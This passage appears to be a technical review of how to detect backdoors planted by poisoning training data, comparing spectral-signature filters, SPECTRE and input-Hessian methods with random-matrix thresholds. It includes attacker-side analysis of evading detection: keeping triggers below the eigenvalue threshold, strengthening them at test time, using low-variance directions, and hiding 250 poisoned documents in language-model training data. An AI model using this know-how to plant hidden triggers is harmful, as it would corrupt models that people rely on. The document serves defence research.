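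Counting exact repeats would probably be more effective than looking for high variance, because 250 photographs with the same colour at the same position would be very unusual, except perhaps for pure black or white. Setting a pixel to a fixed colour removes its natural variation in the poisoned images, which offsets the variance that the shift adds. If the planted colour is one standard deviation from the pixel's usual value, the variance falls by 0.2%. At two standard deviations it rises by 13%, well above the sampling error of about 2%, but the defender would need to know the pixel's normal variance to recognise the rise. Neighbouring pixels would give a fair estimate of it.

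Most detectors instead work on a hidden layer, where the trigger is usually no longer sparse. Each unit combines many inputs, so a change to one pixel affects more activations with each layer. If the shift affects most of the 4,096 entries of the representation, sparse methods have no advantage and the dense threshold √γ applies. Whitening can also remove sparsity, because multiplying by Σ_clean^(−1/2) generally turns a shift confined to a few activations into a dense one, unless the clean activations are uncorrelated.

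There may be exceptions. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that many methods for removing backdoors rely on the backdoor being concentrated in a few neurons. If we again assume constants of one and equal clean variances, checking each activation's variance would detect smaller shifts than the top eigenvalue would if the shift in the deer class affected fewer than about 22 of the 4,096 activations. With five affected activations, the critical shift would be about 2.1σ instead of 4.4σ. At that shift, the defender would know that something was wrong and which activations to look at, but couldn't identify most of the poisoned images because the clean and poisoned groups would overlap too much.

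### Spikes in data and spikes in weights

Hardness assumptions also matter for a different threat, in which the attacker trains the model and the defender receives the finished weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under such assumptions, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, that an attacker can backdoor certain simple models so that no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even with full access to the weights and training data. Eggen and colleagues report practical attacks of this kind on modern trained image classifiers, but only conjecture that the backdoors are undetectable.

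These results don't imply that poisoned training data can be undetectable. A spectral detector tests for a spike in the covariance of the examples' representations, not in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues cite the spectral-signature defence of Tran and colleagues as a reason to think that a backdoor planted through data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

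## Controlled experiments with backdoors planted in image data

Experiments with planted backdoors support several of the theory's predictions. Poison is harder to find when there is less of it, when it is split among several triggers, and when clean examples differ more from one another. Whitening finds much of the poison that the top eigenvector misses. But the spectral-signature filter seems to fail because natural variation exceeds the variation caused by the poison, not because the poison is too weak to detect, as it would be below the 4.4σ threshold. No published experiment appears to have tested that threshold.

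### Spectral signatures on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues planted 250 or 500 images in a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 and trained a ResNet. They picked four pairs of classes by hand, such as horses labeled as deer, and four at random, such as ships labeled as frogs. The trigger was a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, with a random position and colour. They also tried two pixels chosen to look natural, a grey one that could be part of a cloud behind a plane and a brown one that could be dirt on a car.

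With 500 cars added to the cat class, the top singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, a larger increase than the one from 1,194 to 1,613 when planes were added to the bird class. The second-largest singular value rose only from 892 to 1,031.

Tran and colleagues list 18 runs with 250 poisoned images each. After one round of deletion, nine runs had no poisoned images left, four had one, and the other five had between 7 and 57. With 500 poisoned images, no run had more than 7 left. Tran and colleagues then retrained each network on the remaining data. The new networks gave triggered images the target label at most 1.5 percentage points more often than a network trained on clean data did. In the run with 57 poisoned images left, attack success fell from 74% to 2%.

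The filter did best where the backdoor was strongest. In all 12 runs with an attack success rate above 95%, it left at most one poisoned image. In the six runs below 90%, it left 1, 7, 10, 14, 24 and 57. This is expected if training amplifies the trigger, since a network that relies more on the trigger should also give it a larger shift.

The filter failed on raw pixels even when Tran and colleagues turned off data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts the training images and so moves the trigger. The filter worked about as well on VGG, an older type of network, as on the ResNet, leaving at most 23 of 500 poisoned images. They used 500 for VGG because 250 often failed to install the backdoor.

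To test whether natural variation within a class could hide the poison, they merged cats and dogs into a single class called "pets". The filter removed every poisoned image in eight runs with cars labeled as pets, and left at most six in any of the eight runs with pets labeled as cars. This is a fairly mild test because training puts less pressure on the network to separate cats from dogs once they share a label, so the merged class may not vary much more than an ordinary one.

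### Attacks that the top eigenvector misses

Hayase and colleagues found a much larger gap in the same defence. They added images of trucks to the deer class, changing the same single pixel in each, and compared the spectral-signature filter with SPECTRE. They gave both methods the true number of poisoned images, and each method deleted 1.5 times that number of images.

| Poisoned images | Attack success with no defence | Poison caught by spectral signatures | Attack success after retraining | Poison caught by SPECTRE | Attack success after retraining |
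|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 59 | 0.0% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 2.3% | 30 | 0.0% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.0% |

With between about 64 and 256 poisoned images, the attack worked despite the spectral-signature filter. A third defence, which splits the class into two clusters, did no better, catching 54 of 250 poisoned images even though the researchers specified which cluster contained more poison.

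The attack success rates after retraining are noisier than the counts, because Hayase and colleagues retrained only one network per defence on each data set. With 125 poisoned images, the spectral-signature filter caught none, yet attack success rose from 63% to 83%. Hayase and colleagues point out that the filter deleted clean images instead, but deleting 188 of them raises the poisoned fraction only from 2.4% to 2.5%, so chance differences between training runs are a more likely explanation. In a test with three triggers and 125 poisoned images, the filter again caught none, but attack success fell from 62% to 35%.

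Using several triggers helped the attacker, as the theory predicts. Hayase and colleagues put one of two or three trigger pixels on each poisoned training image, and all of them on each test image. Of 500 poisoned images, the spectral-signature filter caught 471 with one trigger pixel, 172 with two and 147 with three. SPECTRE caught at least 486 in all three cases.

The results also depended on the type of trigger. When the trigger was a faint periodic pattern across the whole image, the spectral-signature filter caught only 19 of 500 poisoned images, while SPECTRE caught 493. In two clean-label attacks, which make small adversarial changes to images of the target class, the spectral-signature filter caught all 250 poisoned images in each attack, but when there were 125 it caught one in the first attack and none in the second. SPECTRE caught every poisoned image in both attacks, even when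 there were as few as 31. It also correctly identified the target class in every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time.

### Which parts of SPECTRE matter

Hayase and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of SPECTRE, one without whitening and one that whitened with the ordinary sample covariance. The table compares them with the spectral-signature filter, which uses only the top eigenvector.

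| Attack | Poisoned images | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE without whitening | SPECTRE with ordinary whitening | Full SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| Two periodic patterns | 500 | 176 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Clean-label, GAN | 250 | 47 | 246 | 239 | 250 |
| Clean-label, GAN | 125 | 28 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

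Without whitening, SPECTRE still scores examples along several directions instead of one. For the GAN attack with 250 images, that alone raised the count from 47 to 246. The poison must have produced a large eigenvalue in the raw data, though not always the largest, as in the earlier example where a defender could find the poison along the second eigenvector. For the pixel attacks, scoring more directions helped little or not at all, because the poison's variance was too small to stand out until whitening reduced the variance along the natural directions.

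Ordinary whitening was unreliable. With 500 images and two periodic patterns, it caught fewer poisoned images than no whitening. Robust whitening did at least as well as the alternatives against every attack tested.

SPECTRE chooses its k directions from the same examples it then scores, so the directions may overfit those examples. Hayase and colleagues tried splitting the class in half and using directions learned from one half to score the other, which should prevent overfitting, but this didn't improve the results.

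SPECTRE is much more sensitive to k itself. The next table gives the share of poison it caught, both on average across the attacks and for the worst attack.

| Choice of k | Average share caught | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Chosen automatically | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best possible for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |

Weaker attacks probably need a larger k because their shift ranks lower among the directions of the raw data. A large k is risky because of heavy tails, which the spiked model does not account for. In the GAN attack with 500 images, setting k = 60 made SPECTRE fail completely.

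The number of images deleted mattered less. In three pixel attacks, once SPECTRE had deleted as many images as the attacker had planted, deleting more barely changed the share of poison it caught. If a defender overestimated the amount of poison, the extra deletions would therefore mostly remove clean images.

### Two results for 250 poisoned images

In each of the 18 runs by Tran and colleagues, the spectral-signature filter caught at least 193 of 250 poisoned images. It caught 103 in the main test by Hayase and colleagues. Both groups used CIFAR-10 and the same kind of ResNet, and deleted 375 images per run. They also seem to have inspected the same layer. Hayase and colleagues report representations with 4,096 entries, the expected size for the second-to-last residual unit that Tran and colleagues used (64 filters on an 8 × 8 grid).

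One difference is the pair of classes, since trucks labeled as deer were not among the eight pairs that Tran and colleagues tested. When Hayase and colleagues planted 500 images with a single-pixel trigger for each of nine other pairs, the spectral-signature filter caught between 195, for cars labeled as horses, and 491, for cats labeled as ships and for ships labeled as frogs. With 125 images, it caught at most 15 for eight of the pairs, but 94 for birds labeled as dogs. The choice of classes can therefore change the result by as much as the two papers' results differ.

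The trigger may matter too. Hayase and colleagues reused a pixel from Tran and colleagues, probably the brown one. Tran and colleagues required a working backdoor to succeed about 90% of the time, and they noted that neither of their two natural-looking pixels reached that rate with 250 images. Those two attacks seem to have left 57 and 24 poisoned images, the worst results of the 18. The truck attack, with a success rate of 89%, is more like these weaker attacks than the typical run.

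The filters may also differ. Tran and colleagues subtract the class mean before projecting each example onto the top eigenvector. Hayase and colleagues' pseudocode for the same defence subtracts the mean when finding the eigenvector, but not when computing the scores. If their code does this too, the scores measure distance from the origin instead of from the class mean. Poisoned examples on the side nearer the origin would then get low scores, however far they were from the clean ones.

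No experiment distinguishes between these explanations, but the two results don't contradict each other, because the spike strength depends on more than the number of poisoned images. The finding that PCA fails below 256 poisoned images applies specifically to one pixel on trucks labeled as deer. For seven of the other nine pairs, 125 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate above 90%, so the attack may often work and the filter fail over a wider range of poisoned-image counts.

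SPECTRE also failed on some attacks with the other class pairs. When every poisoned image had the same single-pixel trigger, it caught at least 118 of the 125 for every pair. But when the attack split the 125 images among three different trigger pixels, it caught none for deer labeled as cars, none for frogs labeled as birds and one for dogs labeled as cats. The dog-to-cat attack still worked 67% of the time after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that for some pairs the network merges the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they inspected. If so, inspecting an earlier layer might have worked better.

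### Small leaks in federated learning

In their federated experiments, Wang and colleagues mainly used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with about 100 images per client. A central server picked 50 clients at random in each training round. Each malicious client had ten images of the digit 7 with a black square in the corner, labeled as 1. Every client sent the server the average representation of its images labeled 1, and SPECTRE used these averages to decide which clients to exclude.

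With 15% malicious clients, attack success reached 99% within 1,200 rounds. Even with 3%, all the existing defences that Wang and colleagues tested failed within 12,000 rounds, although SPECTRE lasted longest. They call this backdoor leakage. A filter may exclude most of the malicious clients in a round but rarely all of them, and the effects of those it misses add up because each round continues training the same model. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, by contrast, defenders retrained from scratch for a fixed time, and a few dozen leftover images could be harmless.

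Their solution, shadow learning, trains two models. The backbone model learns from all clients and therefore acquires the backdoor. The shadow model learns only from clients that pass SPECTRE's filter, and stops training early. The method uses the backbone's prediction unless it is the target label, in which case it uses the shadow model's prediction.

| Data set | Malicious clients | Attack success with SPECTRE alone | Attack success with shadow learning |
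|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 15% | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| EMNIST | 45% | 100% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15% | 75.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45% | 90.9% | 18.7% |

Stopping training early prevents the backdoor only if few clients are malicious. With 3% malicious clients, the EMNIST model reached 99% accuracy on ordinary digits while the attack still succeeded at most 1% of the time. With 25%, the model learned the backdoor faster than the digits. The filter therefore needs to remove only enough malicious clients for the model to learn the digits first.

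Both columns of the table use SPECTRE with 32 dimensions, so the improvement does not come from a more sensitive spectral test. It may come from better data, because the shadow model's filter uses representations from the backbone, and only after the backbone has converged on the target class. Wang and colleagues found that waiting for convergence worked better than filtering in every round from the start. Early in training, a network has not yet learned the trigger, so the shift should be small. A filter may also weaken its own signal if it protects the network it inspects, because a network that doesn't learn the trigger won't amplify it. The backbone avoids this problem because it is left unprotected and learns the backdoor.

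Differences among honest clients made the poison much harder to find. In one variant, each client sent the average representation of all its images, not just those labeled 1. With 15% of clients malicious, attack success was 2% when every client had a similar mix of digits and 68% when each had only four of the ten digits, probably because the averages then depended mainly on which digits a client had. When clients averaged only their images labeled 1, attack success stayed at 3% even with four digits each. This is a clearer test of natural variation than the merged "pets" class, because the researchers could control how much the clients differed.

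Wang and colleagues also tested whether the defender needs to know the target label to use the method. With 30% malicious clients, the method identified the label in all 20 runs when the defender could rule out at least one of the ten digits. When the defender had no information about the label, the method sometimes chose the wrong one.

### Where the spectral-signature filter should fail

The measurements by Tran and colleagues make it possible to estimate when natural variation will hide the poison from the top eigenvector. For m poisoned images, the squared singular value along the shift is roughly

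m(1−ε)‖Δ‖² + the scatter within the two groups.

The shift ‖Δ‖ was about 68 for planes among birds, and the same calculation gives about 81 for cars among cats. These values give the first term for any m, and the rest of the measured singular value gives an estimate of the scatter. The results below assume that the shift and the scatter per image stay the same as the number of poisoned images falls.

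| Poisoned images | Singular value, planes among birds | Singular value, cars among cats |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (measured) | 1,613 | 1,884 |
| 250 | 1,255 | 1,453 |
| 125 | 1,013 | 1,157 |
| 62 | 859 | 968 |
| Largest in the clean class | 1,194 | 1,017 |

The poison's estimated singular value falls below the largest natural one somewhere between 250 and 125 poisoned images for the birds, and between 125 and 62 for the cats. The true crossover points are probably higher, since a network that sees fewer triggered images may give the trigger a smaller shift. For trucks among deer, the filter caught nearly all the poisoned images when there were 500 and none when there were 125. The estimate is for different classes, but it predicts failure at about the right number of images without using the BBP threshold.

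The number of poisoned images caught also suggests that natural variation is responsible. Random deletion would catch about 18 of the 250 poisoned images. The spectral-signature filter caught none when the trigger was three pixels and two when it was one periodic pattern. Counts this low would be very unlikely if the top eigenvector pointed in a random direction, but they make sense if it follows some natural difference among deer and the poisoned trucks all sit near the middle of that range. Hayase and colleagues' plots of a two-pixel attack show the poisoned examples mixed with clean ones along the top two directions.

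After robust whitening, SPECTRE caught nearly all the poison in both attacks. The shift was therefore large enough to detect once the natural variances were equal, and the filter had failed even though the shift was well above the detection limit.

### Where SPECTRE fails

SPECTRE's own failure looks more like a threshold effect. With a one-pixel backdoor, it caught 30 of the poisoned images when there were 31, but none when there were 15. If it used 100 dimensions and estimated the clean covariance perfectly, the critical whitened shift ρ would be 4.8 for 31 images and 6.9 for 15. A shift of 6 in both cases would explain the result.

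But the attack itself also stopped working in this range. With 15 poisoned images, it succeeded only 0.1% of the time, so the network had probably not learned the trigger and there may have been little shift to find. The periodic-pattern and clean-label attacks also barely worked with 15 images, and SPECTRE caught none of those images. These experiments therefore can't show whether SPECTRE failed because it reached a statistical limit or because there was too little shift to detect.

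Surprisingly, SPECTRE caught 30 of the 31 images even though the attack worked on only 7.5% of triggered test images. The network may have memorized the 31 training images without learning a rule that carried over to new ones, which could make those 31 easier to separate than the theorems predict. Or SPECTRE may have detected the trucks rather than the pixel, since a truck labeled as a deer is unusual with or without a trigger. Planting mislabeled trucks without the pixel would distinguish the two. A wrong label doesn't seem essential, though, because SPECTRE caught all 31 poisoned images in two clean-label attacks, which had success rates of 5% and 2%.

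### An untested threshold

The experiments agree with the theory about the direction of most effects, but they don't test its exact predictions. No published study appears to have measured the spike strength ℓ and aspect ratio γ for a planted backdoor and checked whether detection fails at √γ. The published numbers aren't enough to check this either. Tran and colleagues report three singular values per class, but the threshold depends on the clean variance in all 4,096 directions. Hayase and colleagues report how many poisoned images each method caught, but not the whitened shift.

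In other research on neural networks, *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) uses the BBP threshold as background for a way to diagnose label noise, and Ettori also uses it to compress language models.

Testing the theory on a backdoor should be fairly easy, because researchers who plant the poison know which images are poisoned and can calculate the clean covariance and the whitened shift directly. They could train one network, project its representations onto 50 fixed directions and draw random subsets of different sizes, which would change γ without changing ε or the shift. The top eigenvalue should leave the noise band when ρ exceeds 1.5 with 250 poisoned images among 5,250, but only when ρ exceeds 2.6 with 25 among 525. A similar test could check the predicted angle between the top eigenvector and the shift. The one angle that Hayase and colleagues report comes from the attack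 with widely scattered poisoned examples, which the simplest model doesn't cover.

The closest existing comparison, in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025), uses the input Hessian instead of a covariance matrix. The input Hessian contains the second derivatives of a model's loss with respect to the pixels of its input. It describes how sharply the loss curves as the image changes, whereas a covariance matrix describes how the examples vary. On MNIST, another collection of handwritten digits, Granziol and Flynn added a small cross to the corner of 10% of the images of digits other than 0 and labeled those images as 0. The cross was clearly visible in the top eigenvector of the trained classifier's input Hessian.

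They then trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of poison. As the poisoned fraction fell, the gap between the largest eigenvalue and the rest disappeared, as did the overlap between the top eigenvector and the trigger, both well before the attack became less effective. Their random matrix calculations predict attack success for linear regression on Gaussian data and match the general shape of the experimental curve, but do not predict where the gap in the CIFAR-10 network should close. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) reports a consistent lag between attack success and a visible eigenvalue on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, again for curvature with respect to the input.

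## Whether a backdoor can work while its eigenvalue stays hidden

A backdoor becomes more reliable gradually as an attacker adds poison, but an eigenvalue leaves the noise band only past a threshold, so some weak backdoors must escape the eigenvalue test. In a linear model whose clean data vary equally in all directions, a trigger below the threshold works at most about 76% of the time, where 50% is chance. An attacker can do much better by using a stronger trigger at test time than in training. Putting the trigger in a direction where clean data hardly vary also helps against a defender who doesn't whiten the data.

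### Attack success in a linear model

Granziol and Flynn study ridge regression, which fits a linear formula to the labels and penalises large weights. Their clean inputs are pure noise, with d independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1. Half of the N training examples are labeled +1 and half −1, regardless of the input. The attacker selects examples labeled −1 that make up a fraction φ of the whole training set, adds a trigger of length α in a fixed direction v to each, and changes their labels to +1. The poisoned fraction ε of the +1 class is then about 2φ. The attack succeeds if the trained formula gives a positive output for a new input with the trigger. Without poison this happens half the time, because the clean labels are random.

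With unlimited data and no penalty, two averages determine the weights. The average of label times input is φαv, because only the poisoned examples contribute to it. The average of each input multiplied by its own transpose is I + φα²vvᵀ. Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives a weight of φα/(1+φα²) along v and zero elsewhere, so the trigger raises the output by

φα²/(1+φα²).

With finite data, the other directions also get small random weights. Their squares add up to roughly c/(1−c), where c = d/N, which is also roughly the variance of the output across new inputs. The success rate is the probability that a Gaussian variable with this mean and variance is positive. It rises in proportion to φ at first and then levels off.

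The next table uses a trigger of strength 2.8 and c = 0.013, the ratio of pixels to training images in MNIST (784 to 60,000). The last two columns describe the eigenvalue test on the target class.

| Poisoned share of the training set | Attack success | Spike strength ℓ | Threshold √γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53% | 0.016 | 0.161 |
| 0.5% | 63% | 0.077 | 0.160 |
| 1% | 73% | 0.151 | 0.160 |
| 2% | 86% | 0.290 | 0.158 |
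| 5% | 97% | 0.648 | 0.154 |

At 1%, the attack works 73% of the time, but its spike is just too weak to produce a separate eigenvalue. With only 60,000 images, the threshold isn't perfectly sharp, so a test on the largest eigenvalue would probably raise an alarm somewhat more often than its nominal rate implies.

Granziol and Flynn's printed formula gives 89% for this case because its mean is twice as large. Their proof drops the contribution of the original labels because it assumes they are balanced, but every poisoned example originally had the label −1. A later, more general formula in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) reduces to the smaller mean in this case.

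### How well a hidden backdoor can work

The same formulas limit the success rate of hidden attacks in general. If φ is small, the target class has about N/2 examples, so ε is about 2φ and γ is about 2c. The spike reaches the threshold when 2φα² = √(2c), or φα² = √(c/2). At that point the output has a mean of at most √(c/2) and a standard deviation of at least √c. The mean is therefore at most 0.707 standard deviations above zero, so the success rate is at most 76%. A ridge penalty shrinks the mean and the noise together and cannot raise this ratio.

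The dimension and the amount of data cancel out, so the attacker can't get past 76% by targeting a larger or smaller dataset. If the labels carried real information, the limit should be even lower, because the trigger would have to outweigh the evidence in the image.

However, the calculation assumes that the attacker uses the same trigger in training and at test time. The spike depends only on the training trigger, while the output depends on both. In the 1% case, an attacker who trains with strength 2.8 and tests with 5.6 succeeds 89% of the time, and testing with 10 raises this to 99%. Strengthening the test trigger doesn't change the training data, so the eigenvalue stays hidden. The attacker is instead limited by how conspicuous the trigger may be in use. Flynn and colleagues give the example of a sticker on a stop sign, which can only be so large.

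Deep networks can learn a trigger more abruptly than the linear model suggests. When Granziol and Flynn poisoned 0.1% of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 2% of the time at one learning rate and 77% at a rate three times higher. With 0.3% poisoned, the figures were 71% and 90%. The linear model has no learning rate, so it can't predict where a deep network will fall between these results.

The gap that Hayase and colleagues observed between about 64 and 256 poisoned images has a different cause, because SPECTRE could detect the poison after whitening.

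### Finding the trigger in the trained model

Granziol and Flynn look for the trigger in the input Hessian, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, because it depends on a model trained with the labels, while the covariance matrix is computed without them. For linear regression with one output, the input Hessian is the weight vector multiplied by its own transpose, so it has a single nonzero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector points along the weights. The more familiar Hessian with respect to the weights is, for linear regression, proportional to the uncentred covariance matrix of the inputs, so it is no more sensitive to poison than the tests already described.

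In the linear model, the direction of the weights has no detection threshold. With 1% of the data poisoned, the squared cosine between the weights and the trigger is about 0.05, whereas the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix has no overlap with the trigger in the limit. An overlap of 0.05 may be enough to reveal a trigger that covers only a few pixels. For a trigger spread evenly over four pixels, each of the four weights would be about three standard deviations above the noise, and four such weights in one corner of an image would be easy to notice.

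In the MNIST test by Granziol and Flynn, poisoning reduced accuracy on clean images only from 88.2% to 87.8%, and the trigger worked 80% of the time. The cross appeared in the top eigenvector, and the second eigenvector looked the same as the top eigenvector of a clean model, so the poison had added a new direction and moved the natural one from first to second. Blurring the image around the ten brightest pixels of the top eigenvector restored the clean model's answer for about 87% of triggered images.

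The results for larger models were weaker. A network trained on ImageNet showed the same lag as the CIFAR-10 one, with the trigger fading from the top eigenvector before the attack stopped working. Granziol and Flynn also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to answer harmful questions when the prompt contained a password. The password's five tokens ranked between about 30,000th and 49,000th in the clean model's top eigenvector and between 57th and 97th in the poisoned model's. That rise would stand out to a defender who knew the password, but anyone else would first have to check more than fifty tokens with larger entries, the largest about forty times as large.

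Granziol offers an explanation for the lag in deep networks. The argument uses kernel regression, a model of very wide networks that makes predictions by measuring how similar a new input is to each training example. The poison adds a spike to the input Hessian equal to

R × (the change in output caused by the poison)².

For a linear kernel, R is a constant of order one, so an effective attack is also visible. For a bell-shaped similarity function of width w, R = r²/w⁴, where r is the distance between the triggered test input and the poisoned training examples. If they nearly coincide, R is close to zero, and the attack can work fully without leaving a visible spike. This happens because the poisoned examples create a hill in the model's output, and the triggered input lands at the top, where the slope is zero.

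A covariance test may still detect a backdoor that this test misses. The distance r is measured between triggered inputs and poisoned ones, while a covariance test depends on the shift between poisoned and clean examples. In a CIFAR-10 network with 1% poisoned data, Granziol found that triggered images from all nine other classes moved into a compact region near the target class in the last hidden layer, which would weaken both tests. If the triggered images merged completely with the target class, the shift would vanish in that layer. Hayase and colleagues suspect this happened in some of SPECTRE's failures.

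### When a stronger trigger weakens the attack

Flynn and colleagues show that a very strong training trigger can make up for a small amount of poison only up to a point. In their model, the clean examples form two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix. As before, the attacker takes a fraction φ of the training set from the −1 class, adds a trigger to these examples, and changes their labels to +1. The test-time trigger has a fixed strength, and the attacker chooses only the training strength α.

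The attack depends on the trigger alignment, which is the average weight that the trained model places on the trigger direction. For squared loss, clean variance 1 in every direction and a trigger perpendicular to μ, their formula without a ridge penalty becomes

φα(1 + 2(1−φ)M) / (1 + M + φ(1 + (1−φ)M)α²), with M = ‖μ‖².

The numerator grows with α and the denominator with α², so the alignment rises to a peak and then falls. Regression fits the poisoned examples to an output of +1, and a longer trigger requires a smaller weight to reach that output. The trigger used at test time stays the same length, so the smaller weight makes it less effective.

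The peak also appears with logistic loss, which is closer to what classifiers use in practice. Once the model classifies the poisoned examples confidently, they have almost no further influence on training. Flynn and colleagues prove that the alignment then falls at least as fast as (log α)/α.

A stronger training trigger also raises accuracy on clean inputs. Poisoned examples come from the −1 class but are labeled +1, so they train the model to associate the −1 class's own features with the wrong label. When the trigger is strong, the model can fit these examples by relying on the trigger instead. As α grows, the weights approach those of a model trained on the clean examples alone.

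This improves accuracy only because the data are limited. Scaling all the weights up or down doesn't change a linear classifier's decisions, so with unlimited data a larger weight on μ would make no difference once the weight on the trigger had become negligible. With limited data, the weights also contain random noise, and a larger weight on μ makes that noise matter less. For the plane and car classes of CIFAR-10, with about a third as many dimensions as examples, Flynn and colleagues calculate that this noise accounts for 20% of the variance in the model's output, while the trigger accounts for less than 0.5%.

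They checked these predictions with logistic regression on the same two classes and on Gaussian data with matching means and covariances, and the results followed the theory closely. They then trained a ResNet-18, a standard deep network, on the two classes with 5% of the data poisoned and a 2 × 2 corner patch as the trigger. Averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose with the training strength, while attack success peaked and then declined. The theory doesn't cover deep networks, so this result is evidence that the pattern is more general but doesn't test the exact formulas.

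Flynn and colleagues do not discuss detection, but their formula implies that the trigger with the highest alignment is usually visible. At the peak,

φα² = (1+M)/(1+(1−φ)M),

which is at least 1, and a ridge penalty only makes it larger. The spike strength in the target class is at least 2φα²/(1+2φ)². With 5% of the training set poisoned, this is at least 1.65, above the threshold for any γ up to about 2.7. The deer class, with γ = 0.78, is well within that range. The true spike is stronger still, because the poisoned examples also differ from their new class by 2μ.

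A careful attacker would therefore keep the strength below the value that maximizes the alignment. With 1% poisoned, c = 0.013 and no difference between the class means, the alignment peaks at a strength of 10, where the spike is twelve times the threshold. At a strength of 2.88, the spike just reaches the threshold and the alignment is still 53% of its maximum, so the attacker can avoid producing a separate eigenvalue by giving up about half of the trigger's effect.

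### Triggers along directions of little variance

So far the direction of the trigger hasn't mattered, because clean data varied equally in every direction. Flynn and colleagues prove for squared loss that, when the variances differ, the most damaging trigger of a given length lies along the direction in which clean data varies least. The proof assumes that the trigger is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the class means, as most directions are in high dimensions. In the ResNet-18 experiment, triggers along low-variance directions of the image data were also the most effective.

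The reason is easiest to see in ordinary least squares, which has no ridge penalty. Whitening the inputs doesn't change its predictions, because the weights adjust to compensate. Attack success therefore depends on the whitened shift ρ, the trigger's length in standard deviations of the clean data. For a trigger of a given length, ρ is largest in the direction where the clean data vary least.

Suppose clean data have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 0.01. As before, 1% of the data is poisoned and c = 0.013. A trigger of length 0.8 along an ordinary direction works 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A trigger of the same length along the low-variance direction has ρ = 8 and works 99.9% of the time.

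A defender who looks at the top eigenvector of the raw data will miss this attack. The poison raises the variance along the trigger from 0.01 to about 0.02, while chance alone produces sample variances of up to 1.34 in other directions. Whitening with the true clean covariance, however, gives a spike strength of 1.23, well above the threshold of 0.16. Ordinary principal component analysis is weakest, and whitening strongest, in the direction that suits the attacker best. By the same argument, the 76% limit still holds for a backdoor hidden from a defender who whitens perfectly, as long as the trigger is the same in training and at test time.

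Real defenders can't whiten perfectly, and SPECTRE's initial projection could discard the direction of least variance. SPECTRE caught most of the poison in the experiments of Hayase and colleagues, so enough of the shift caused by their triggers must have been in the directions it retained. It is unclear whether an attacker could deliberately put more of the shift in the discarded directions, because the attacker chooses pixels while the defender inspects a hidden layer, and a low-variance direction in the image may not correspond to one in the representation.

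A ridge penalty limits how much the attacker gains. The trigger alignment depends on the direction only through

vᵀ(λI + τC)⁻¹v,

where C is the clean covariance, λ is the penalty and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the penalty, the clean covariance and the amount of data. Once the clean variance along v is much smaller than λ/τ, reducing it further makes almost no difference. Using a low-variance direction requires a large weight, and the penalty discourages large weights.

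### How the necessary amount of poison grows

For a fixed shift, the detection threshold can be turned into a number of examples. If m of the n examples in the inspected set are poisoned, the top eigenvalue separates when

m(1−ε) > √(nd) × σ²/‖Δ‖².

The required number grows with the square root of the dataset size. With 4,096 dimensions and a shift of 6σ, it increases as follows.

| Examples inspected | Poisoned examples at the threshold | Poisoned share |
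|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | 132 | 2.5% |
| 50,000 | 401 | 0.80% |
| 500,000 | 1,260 | 0.25% |
| 5,000,000 | 3,978 | 0.08% |

In this case, 250 poisoned examples produce a separate eigenvalue in a set of 5,250 but not in a set of more than about 19,000.

That matters little in the linear model with equal variances, because a fixed number of examples also stops working as a backdoor as Nd grows. The ratio of the mean output to its standard deviation is roughly mα²/√(Nd), so the number of examples the attack needs grows with √(Nd), as does the number at which they can be detected. This is why the 76% limit doesn't depend on the size of the data.

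Language models seem to behave differently. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If the required number had grown with the square root of the dataset's size, the largest model would have needed more than four times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. They saw a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

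The linear model can reproduce a constant number if clean data never vary along the trigger at all. This is a reasonable description of a phrase that appears only in poisoned documents. The weight on the trigger then depends on the poisoned examples and the ridge penalty alone, and the trigger raises the output by

mα²/(λN + mα²).

If the total penalty λN stays fixed as the dataset grows, the effect depends on m and not on the poisoned share. This is only an analogy, since a language model isn't a linear regression, but it suggests why a rare trigger might need a nearly constant number of examples. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that a single poisoned example can suffice for a linear model. In their bound for classifiers, however, the length this example needs grows with the size of the training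 set. They do not study whether a defender could detect it.

### Hiding 250 documents in a language model's training data

If 250 poisoned documents are enough to implant a backdoor at any scale, while the number needed for detection grows in proportion to √(nd), then more training data favors the attacker. Using 20 times as many training documents raises the critical shift by a factor of about 2.1. If the representations also became three times as wide, the factor would be about 2.8.

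The poison makes up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, which would imply about 156 million documents in total if clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones. With one 5,120-entry vector per document and the same clean variance σ² in every entry, the critical shift for the top eigenvalue would be about 60σ. A typical clean document lies only about 72σ from the mean.
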